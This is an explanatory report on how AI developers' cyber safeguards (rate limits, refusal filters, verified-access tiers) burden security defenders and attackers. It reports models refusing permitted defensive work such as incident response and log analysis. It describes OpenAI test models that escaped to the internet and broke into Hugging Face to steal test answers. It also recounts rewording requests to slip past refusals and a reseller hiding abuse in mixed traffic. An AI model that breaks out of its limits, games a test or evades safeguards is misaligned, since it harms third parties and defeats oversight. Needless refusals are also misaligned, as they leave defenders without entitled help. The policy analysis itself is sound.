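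The appeals figure also doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because someone with 5,000 disposable accounts has little reason to appeal and an honest user may switch to another company's model instead. Security professionals would learn much more from separate figures for cyber bans, including how many were overturned.

### Why security work reaches the limits

Defenders' traffic often resembles an attacker's because they need to do a lot of work quickly, such as scanning all of a large program. Reading a million-line program once, at an average of ten tokens per line, uses ten million tokens. At the Start tier's limit for Fable 5, that takes only about 20 minutes. But under a strict limit like the bucket in the earlier example, an agent that needs one action for each of 5,000 files would take 48 hours.

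Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. How quickly it uses up a limit depends on what the developer counts. If the developer counts the agent's actions, starting an ordinary fuzzing tool uses only one, even though the tool then runs millions of tests on the user's own machine. An agent that writes and tries each input itself may use thousands of actions for much the same purpose.

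Incident response is probably the worst case, because the work is urgent and sudden. A team that normally uses little AI may have to search the logs of 500 machines in one night. Anthropic treats unusual spikes in an account's use as one sign of abuse, and responding to a break-in produces such a spike in the victim's own account. Limits meant only to protect the servers can also delay the work. Under OpenAI's rule of thumb, going from one million to ten million input tokens a minute takes six increases, or roughly an hour and a half. A team that reaches its spending cap on Anthropic's API must wait until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap, though the team can contact support for urgent needs.

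### Limits that tighten as suspicion rises

A developer can reduce this burden by applying strict limits only to suspicious accounts. Suppose accounts start with no limit, and a detector flags 90 percent of attackers one hour into the session, along with 2 percent of honest users. Each flagged account then gets the bucket of 200 permits, refilled at 100 an hour.

By the six-hour review, a flagged attacker has taken 1,200 actions before the flag and up to 700 after it, for a total of up to 1,900, while an unflagged attacker has taken 7,200. The average across all attackers is 2,430 actions.

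| Rule | Attacker's average actions before the review | Honest users slowed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7,200 | None |
| The same bucket for everyone | 800 | All who need more than 800 actions in six hours |
| The bucket only after a flag | 2,430 | Up to 2% |

The flat limit is about three times as effective against attackers, but it makes the service almost useless for large scans. The limit applied after a flag prevents two-thirds of the attacker's actions and leaves at least 98 percent of honest users unaffected. It is probably the better choice for a general coding service, but a flat limit may be justified for a model that could do great damage in a few hundred actions.

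A limit based on suspicion depends on the detector's accuracy, and the 2 percent is an average over all honest users. Penetration testers will be flagged far more often than web designers, so many testers would face the strict limit anyway. One remedy is to give vetted users higher allowances.

Developers already use some measures of this kind, such as OpenAI's temporary suspensions of API access. OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating the system behind them and may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, though it expects to affect only a small portion of traffic. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their account reach certain thresholds, and it can put an organisation on hold for unusual activity even if a particular member has done nothing wrong. For accounts that show signs of misuse, it can also switch off just the tool that lets Claude operate a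 computer, so the user keeps the rest of the service.

A threshold based on the number of flags affects large and small customers differently. At a false-positive rate of 0.56 percent, an honest company with 10,000 sessions gets about 56 false flags, and one with 100 sessions will usually get none or one. A threshold of 50 flags would catch the large company and miss a small attacker. A threshold based on the share of sessions flagged would be fairer, but an attacker could lower that share by adding harmless traffic. The reseller with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests to avoid detection.

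Limiting something closer to the harm than requests or tokens may help. A developer could, for example, limit how many outside organisations' systems an agent may probe in a day, when the session reveals the targets. The hacker Fagerland watched averaged nearly 60 websites a day. A company scanning its own code would not come near such a limit, however many files it read, and most penetration testers work for only a few clients at a time. Researchers who survey the whole internet for vulnerable servers would still need an exemption.

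## What the safeguards cost security research and defence

A false positive may delay a security professional by a minute, or leave them without an important tool during a break-in. Researchers have begun to measure how often models refuse defensive work, but there is much less evidence about how much damage these refusals do.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at Scale AI published in March 2026, uses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this US contest, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The responses came from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All the prompts came from defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

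| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |
| Stating authorisation, after researchers removed the statement | 13.7% |

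Claude refused 19.5 percent of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. Refusals were easier to predict from a prompt's meaning than from particular words in it. A program that used each prompt's embedding, which represents its meaning, had an AUC of 0.827, while one that used only the offensive words and the statements of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, little better than chance. A question about how a piece of malware survives a restart means the same thing whoever asks it, so a model that decides what to refuse by meaning alone will treat defenders and attackers alike.

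The result that attracted the most attention, that models refused almost twice as often when a user claimed authorisation, comes from a small sample. The published percentages imply that only about 110 to 140 prompts stated authorisation, so about ten prompts account for the fall in refusals from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall may be chance, because models sometimes answer a request they have just refused, and the study describes no control in which the researchers sent the same prompts again unchanged. By the same arithmetic, the 50 percent refusal rate for prompts that combined offensive words with a claim of authorisation is about five refusals out of ten prompts. If the effect is real, it looks like an overreaction, because a bare claim of permission deserves little weight in either direction.

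The method of counting refusals is a bigger problem. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which can easily occur in a helpful answer. A model that examined a suspicious file and correctly called it "potentially malicious" would have counted as refusing, so the figure for malware analysis is probably too high.

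Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand and judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50 percent. The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. If the search overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5 percent instead of 12.2 percent. That correction is uncertain because the 200 responses were not typical of the full set, and the search flagged refusals four times as often in them.

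Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. To train competitors, one student asked for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama refused, then gave a complete answer when the researchers reworded the stated purpose. Such a program is just as useful to an intruder, and Anthropic now classifies password guessing as high-risk dual use. The study included no prompts from attackers, so it cannot show how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped. It also does not report whether teams that met more refusals did worse in the competition.

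### Measurements on current models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are several generations old, and developers now do most of their blocking with separate classifiers. CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, provides a much more current measurement. Some of them work at depthfirst, a security company.

They tested ten models on 430 known software flaws, with three separate tasks for each flaw. The models had to find and explain the flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept that demonstrated it, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable attack. The researchers counted 587 tasks as safe, made up of the 430 analysis tasks and the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2. They counted the other 703 tasks as risky.

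Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models refused only 15 of the 3,870 safe and risky requests they received.

Some of the closed models' refusals follow the developer's policy, while others seem to conflict with it. GPT-6 Astra, at the lower end of the range, refused all 157 low-risk proofs of concept but only five of the 430 analysis tasks. OpenAI has decided that the public version of Astra should not write proofs of concept, so nearly all of these refusals are deliberate. Claude Opus 5.5, at the upper end, refused the same 157 proofs of concept and about 209 of the analysis tasks, although Anthropic's stated policy lets every user search source code for flaws.

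Opus 5.5 refused analysis mostly in one part of the benchmark. The published figures imply that it completed nearly all of the 190 tasks that named the files to search and asked for a structured finding, but only about one in seven of the other 240. Three-quarters of those 240 came from a collection of web applications and services, most of which were running as live targets that the agent could probe. Either the open-ended wording or the live target may have triggered the classifier. If so, a developer who asks a general question about a running copy of her own product could be blocked far more often than Anthropic's policy suggests.

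The benchmark somewhat overstates how much the safeguards hinder Opus 5.5's users, because it counts a switch to a weaker model as a refusal. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were such switches. The results are also less certain because each model attempted each task only once and the line between safe and risky is debatable. Pairs of expert ratings fell on the same side of that line 82.4 percent of the time.

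Some evidence suggests that the line is in a sensible place. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished proofs of concept and asked it to develop them into exploits. At level 4, it succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks with a proof of concept and 15 without one. At level 3, it succeeded in 17 of 24 with one and 14 without. The benefit to an attacker rose sharply between levels 2 and 3, so refusing demonstrations at the two lowest levels hinders defenders more than attackers.

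For the closed models, the companies' filters and fallbacks, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5 percent of the refusals. This is mildly good news for defenders, because a company can adjust a filter or switch it off for one customer without retraining the model.

The filters also differ in how far a task gets before they block it. All but two of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate, while Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before it was stopped. A late block wastes an honest user's time and may not stop an attacker. In 12 tasks that ended in a refusal, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the agent's files.

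Figures on refusals need checking, because a model can fail to answer for other reasons. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42 percent of the time. The researchers withdrew the figure after finding that they had counted failures of Anthropic's overloaded servers as refusals. In their 400 runs on four models, most of them small or old, no refusal persisted after one reminder that the test was authorised.

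None of these newer studies measures refusals in incident response, the work of investigating and ending a break-in. The best evidence on such refusals is a single case.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI agents to use it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

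Hugging Face first sent the log to commercial hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the credentials never left Hugging Face. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

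*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a later technical account from Hugging Face identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic's July categories list log analysis and incident response as benign, so these refusals appear to be errors under its own rules.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Before this was known, Hugging Face had written that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", which was true only because OpenAI had reduced or removed its safeguards for the test.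 The case is good evidence that safeguards can block forensic work, but it reveals little about which models criminals choose.

The delay may have been short. Bianco, a researcher at Cisco's security group Talos, writes in *The safety penalty* (2026) that the switch slowed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the length of the delay. Forlini dates the attack to July 9–13, but it is unclear whether the agent was still active when the hosted models refused.

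Most organisations would have lost more time than Hugging Face, which works with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to run one. A hospital's security team, for example, would have had to choose a model, find processors and test the set-up while investigating a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

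### What practitioners report

Complaints from 2026 include classifier mistakes and objections to what the rules prohibit. A product engineer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), describes both. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. Patching is benign under Anthropic's categories, so this was a false positive. The engineer also asked whether published attack code could be adapted for use against their services, and Claude refused. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, so that refusal was probably intended.

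The block Helton ran into in April was harder to justify. He had asked Claude Code to identify interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer performs certain actions on stored code.

Restrictions on exploits can also make it harder to decide what to fix. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may be unable to reach the flaw, or it may depend on a rare configuration. A team that cannot test its findings may spend a week on a harmless flaw and leave a serious one until later. The report also says that even verified professionals may get a full answer one day and a shortened answer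 or a refusal to the same request on another.

Security staff can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an exercise at ExtraHop, a company that sells threat detection. Its staff asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known Windows flaw, and many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most of them completed the investigation when the staff instead gave them a step-by-step task that described the suspicious network behaviour. One major model refused every version. An experienced analyst can find a wording that works after a few attempts, but an automated system may just report that the investigation failed.

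Attackers can also exploit the refusals of defenders' tools, as WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reports from research by the security company ESET.

Many of these critics have a commercial interest. ExtraHop, Cisco and ESET sell security products, and NCC Group sells security testing. A vendor whose product works with several models benefits when customers worry about depending on one. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it also gains when defenders use them. These interests are a reason to discount broad claims about the industry, but less reason to doubt the specific incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also acknowledge that their safeguards interrupt legitimate security work.

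### The move to several models and open weights

Some security companies have responded by making their products less dependent on any one model. TechTarget reports that fifteen vendors founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in July 2026. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The alliance has proposed a design that keeps security records and controls separate from the AI models, so a customer can replace a model without rebuilding the rest. When one model refuses a request, the system can send it to another model or to ordinary software.

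Other teams run open-weight models on their own machines. Paolo Stagno of the security company Crowdfense told InternetUA that his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and local ones to find flaws and write exploits. One reason is secrecy, because an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before anyone had a patch.

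Refusals therefore explain only part of the shift. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, found that no single model detected more than 40 percent of the flaws in its tests and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A company would therefore have reason to use several models even if none refused.

The models that refuse least are often Chinese. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open models such as GLM. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes the same point about Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese model only after other models had failed. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the security chief at the vendor Cequence Security, called this ironic because so many cyber threats originate in China. Defenders can avoid sending data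 to the developer by running the weights on their own servers. But those whose employers or clients forbid Chinese models have fewer alternatives when a hosted model refuses.

### Whether the burden is unequal

Critics argue that safeguards slow defenders down while attackers use another model. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, published by WWT, which sells security services, says that blanket refusals stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense". It cites the attacker at Hugging Face, which never used a protected commercial service. But that attacker was a test system whose developer had removed the protections, so the case does not show an attacker choosing to avoid safeguards.

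The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose that safeguards block everything attackers try to do on a hosted model. Eighty percent of the attackers switch to an open model, and the rest give up. The safeguards also block 30 percent of defenders' work, and defenders can move a share r of that blocked work to an open model. If the open model is e times as useful as the hosted one, the losses are:

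attackers' loss = 1 − 0.8e

defenders' loss = 0.3 × (1 − re)

| Usefulness of the open model (e) | Attackers' loss | Defenders' loss if they can move 20% of blocked work | Defenders' loss if they can move 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 27% | 18% |

In each row, attackers lose a larger share of what the hosted model gave them than defenders do. But if every attacker switched to the model that is 90 percent as useful, they would lose only 10 percent, much less than the 25 percent that unprepared defenders lose. The critics' claim therefore depends on attackers being better at switching than defenders, since defenders can use a good open model too.

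Attackers may well switch models more easily, because they don't need a purchasing department's approval or a client's permission to use one. They can also usually choose when to attack, while defenders have to respond when a break-in happens. Defenders could remove some of this advantage by preparing. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and arrange a fallback in advance.

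#### How far open models lag

Open models seem to be good enough for many attackers who exploit known flaws. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested all did better than the protected closed models. They produced working results for 59 to 64 percent of the risky tasks the researchers could check, while GPT-5.6 Terra managed 41.4 percent and Opus 4.8 managed 21.6 percent, partly because filters stopped those two. The other five closed models produced none.

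These results may not carry over to new flaws. Many of the flaws in the benchmark have published exploits, which the models could have seen in training. Harder tasks can also reveal large differences between models that look similar on easier ones, as they did between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Bianco says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but he gives no measurement. The lag probably matters little to someone attacking unpatched websites and much more to someone looking for an unknown flaw in a well-defended system.

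#### Whether attackers switch

Bianco also says, without naming a case, that state-sponsored attackers moved to self-hosted models after developers banned them. Some probably did. But GTG-1002 chose Claude Code, although a group with state backing could surely have run an open model, and other attackers used stolen keys to access Claude. These choices suggest that the attackers didn't think open models were as good.

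Some attackers combine models, as the hacker whom Fagerland watched appeared to do, so blocking one part of the work may only move that part elsewhere. Developers see only their own traffic, so they can't count the attackers who left or never came. The known cases show that some attackers don't switch, but not what share do.

#### How much defensive work is blocked

The 30 percent in the example is only illustrative, as the real figure varies greatly by job. A programmer who occasionally fixes a security bug may almost never see a block. Five of the closed models in CyberDualEval would have refused every proof of concept an unverified tester asked for. The burden therefore falls mainly on a small group of specialists, but other people rely on their work. If a tester fails to confirm a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs it remains exposed.

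The critics are right that the safeguards substantially hinder some defenders, and that an attacker exploiting known flaws can often avoid them. Their stronger claim, that the safeguards barely hinder attackers, is unproven for difficult attacks and doesn't fit the effort some attackers put into getting access to Claude.

### The developers' case for accepting the cost

OpenAI treats the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger safeguards. If models without their usual safeguards can break into another company while trying to pass a test, a criminal could do serious damage with the same abilities. WWT concedes this, calling the incident the clearest demonstration yet of why refusals exist. OpenAI responds to the burden on defenders by checking who they are and giving approved users wider access.

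Developers can also argue that strict safeguards let them release models they would otherwise hold back, which was Anthropic's reason for the wide safety margin in Fable 5. A model that refuses some security tasks is more useful to most defenders than one they cannot use at all, like Fable 5 during the export controls of June 2026.

People can also recover more easily from a wrongly blocked request than from a wrongly allowed one. A blocked tester can usually try another model or do the work by hand, but a company cannot recall its customers' records once a thief has copied them. This argument is much weaker during a break-in, when delaying the defender can also lead to stolen records.

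Delaying attackers can be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. If the strongest hosted model can find flaws that open models will not be able to find for another six months, blocking attackers' access gives software owners six months to find and patch them first. But the owners need access to the strong model during that time, because if the safeguards block them too, the flaws will still be there when the open models catch up.

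## Verified access for security professionals

Some security professionals run into these filters and limits every day. The developers' main remedy is verified access, in which they confirm facts about a user outside the conversation, such as her identity, employer and work, and then loosen the safeguards on her account. She goes through the check once and doesn't have to justify each request.

The threshold rule shows why verified access can make sense. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the people who asked to test a company's login page were attackers, but among those with evidence the developer could confirm, the figure was 0.2 percent. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for blocking was 1 percent, so the developer should refuse the unverified user and help the verified one. But looser safeguards also let an impostor do more damage. If the damage were ten times greater, the threshold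 would fall to about 0.1 percent, and the same evidence would no longer be enough. More dangerous work therefore calls for stronger evidence, which is the reason for tiered access.

Verifying a user doesn't show whether she may test a particular server, so Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic can't check each time whether it is kept.

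### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave invited organisations access to Mythos so that they could secure critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted professionals. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners with access in April had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations.

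Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The program offers professionals three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos. Individual researchers can now use Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
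|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also proof of the testers' credentials | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
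| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The bans described earlier, on denial-of-service attacks and extortion among other things, apply in every tier.

Anthropic now lists malware analysis and incident response under Defense Access, although its July policy classed incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign. Unverified users may still try both kinds of work, but malware analysts who want to avoid interruptions now need approval.

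The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An in-house team must show that its organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with an independent audit certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme at least a year old. It must also show its own skill through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as accreditation by the industry body CREST or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

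Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, because most operators need to defend their systems rather than attack them. Applicants for an upper tier who qualify for a lower one can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

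OpenAI started its verified access scheme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed basing access on identity and trust because a request's wording rarely reveals its purpose.

Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* describes a later specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted users. It could look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.

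OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on a local copy.

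In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work and originally removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. Red adds specially trained models for penetration testing and exploit development.

In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its filters and 2.0 percent with Blue access. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself refused. Saebo and colleagues traced nearly all the closed models' refusals to filters and fallbacks, so what stops a professional evidently depends on the task. For the riskiest work, a developer may have to train another model as well as switch off a filter.

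By late November, OpenAI offered this access:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
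| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

So Blue users have to choose between looser safeguards and OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI says it is working to loosen Astra's safeguards for these users.

The capabilities of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, show why the company added another approval. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. An attacker who stole an account with access to this model could do far more damage than with a Blue account.

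### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its equivalent in September 2026. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program has more than 650 partners. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which works with CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes and checks patches. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on.

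Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis for defensive or academic purposes. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their background, including their security history and ethical record. Google promises only to reply as soon as it can.

### Three applicants

Consider a lone bug-bounty hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws to companies, a testing firm with four staff, and a hospital's security team. If their documents are in order, they can expect roughly these results:

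| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty hunter | Defense Access only | Blue only | No route for individuals |
| Small testing firm | Red Team Access, then a second approval for client work | Can apply for Red, but client work appears to be excluded | Possible, but not a priority |
| Hospital team | Defense Access | Blue | In a priority group |

#### The bug-bounty hunter

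The hunter needs a paid Claude plan, a physical government ID and a phone for a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital driving licences. It counts independent bounty research as internal use, so she needs no further approval to examine companies' products within their bounty rules.

Approval can come the same day. One newsletter writer hit a block in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). This was under the earlier version of the programme, which had a single level of access.

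Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. A company may want a working exploit before it pays a bug bounty hunter the full reward, and the hunter can't easily tell in advance where confirmation ends and exploit development begins. Setting up a firm would not necessarily solve the problem, because the firm would need credentials in its own name.

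OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, a special account-security setting and a physical security key. Applicants must be at least 18 and live in a region where the company offers Daybreak. The hunter then gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but no access to the specialised cyber models. Her options have narrowed since August, when OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to individuals.

#### The testing firm

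A two-year-old firm with none of the credentials that Anthropic accepts on their own can still apply for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration, public information about its services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Uncertified testers don't count toward the two, however skilled they are. The firm also needs an Enterprise or API account, because Anthropic limits its cheaper Team plan to Defense Access.

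Red Team Access by itself covers only the firm's own systems, not its clients'. To test those, the firm must also register a "managed service", in which its staff run the model and clients receive finished reports but never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to review such services in about a week. On the published targets, this review and the one for Red Team Access take about three weeks if done one after the other, so a firm with a test starting in a few days will have to use other tools. The firm could save time by registering the service once it has Defense Access, but it can't develop exploits until it has Red Team Access, whose reviews are running late.

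OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret. Users may test systems they don't own with explicit permission, and Red is meant for authorised security assessments. But *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* allows access only for internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". Read literally, that rules out the small firm's main business, even though a large company's own red team could do the same work. OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner programme. The firm should get a written answer about client work before it relies on Daybreak.

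#### The hospital

The hospital probably fits the schemes best. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and the scheme covers the log analysis and malware work needed to respond to a break-in. To apply, the hospital supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain account controls. Any outside firm it hires to test its network has to apply separately.

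A two-day review is still long during an attack, when an agent may need only hours to steal records. The hospital might lose more time after approval, because on most products an administrator has to turn on access for particular staff. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud service wait about five more business days, and on one such service, Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic currently admits only organisations exempt from its data-retention rule. The hospital therefore needs to apply, assign access and try a harmless test case well before an incident.

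OpenAI's Blue tier covers similar work. Persona, which also handles identity documents for Anthropic, first runs a business check on the hospital, and OpenAI then makes its own assessment. Cost may have become less of an obstacle in September, when OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Google names healthcare among its priorities, but the hospital would need to be a Google Cloud customer.

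### Protecting accounts with wider access

Attackers have reason to steal verified accounts, because a thief gets the access that the owner was approved for. Suppose a developer approves 10,000 users, 20 of whom are impostors, and thieves then take over another 100 accounts. Better login security would do more good than stricter vetting in this case. Stopping 90 percent of the thefts would cut the number of accounts controlled by attackers from 120 to 30, while catching every impostor would only cut it to 100.

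A fake login page can capture a password and a one-time code, which a thief can use immediately. Phishing-resistant login prevents this with a cryptographic key tied to the real site's address, so a response produced for a fake site won't work on the real one. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to keep at least one such key on a physical device it can't be copied from. Users who lose every login method and recovery key may permanently lose their account, so a spare device is worthwhile.

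Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login in its two upper tiers and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. On the same date, Defense Access users must stop using long-lived API keys. Until then, keys have to expire within seven days.

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. At the 1,200 actions an hour assumed earlier, a key stolen on its first day could support about 200,000 actions in a week, while a credential that lasted one hour would allow 1,200. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a way to issue short-lived credentials automatically. The customer's program proves its identity through a system it already uses, such as its cloud account, and receives a temporary credential limited to certain tasks, so there is no permanent Anthropic key to steal. An intruder who controls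 the customer's machine can still request new credentials from it, so the machine needs protection too. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

None of these controls stops an employee with legitimate access from misusing it. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people could do so. Only members of the team named in the application may use the upper tiers, and the organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices and outgoing network traffic. In Anthropic's Console, administrators count towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the wider access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Google requires its partners to track which employees use the model. An approved tester could still attack a company that never hired her, so the developer also needs to monitor approved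 accounts. Anthropic normally requires data retention for this reason.

Resale would also undo the check, because if an approved company lets its customers type requests into the model, people the developer has never vetted get the looser safeguards. OpenAI and Google forbid partners from passing on their access. Anthropic lets an approved firm's own staff use the model for client work and, in Defense Access, allows some products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. These rules make sense because resellers have supplied fraudulent accounts, but they also keep wider access out of many of the security tools that small organisations buy.

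Wider access also increases the damage an agent can do by mistake. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards pose risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run them in isolated environments and add a separate review of risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* says the company trained that model to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI's own test models broke into Hugging Face, so customers have good reason to enforce the scope themselves as well.

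### Who is left out and who decides

Newcomers find it hardest to enter the upper tiers. A beginner can get Defense Access or Blue as an individual, but the evidence Anthropic accepts for offensive work consists largely of applicants' past achievements, such as certifications, published research and flaws they were credited with finding. People with access to the strongest models can build such a record faster. This puts beginners at a disadvantage, but they can still learn on practice systems with ordinary security tools and open-weight models. A supervised tier for students would help, with a university responsible for the users and access limited to practice targets.

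Location is a harder barrier because an applicant can do little about it. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to provide access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

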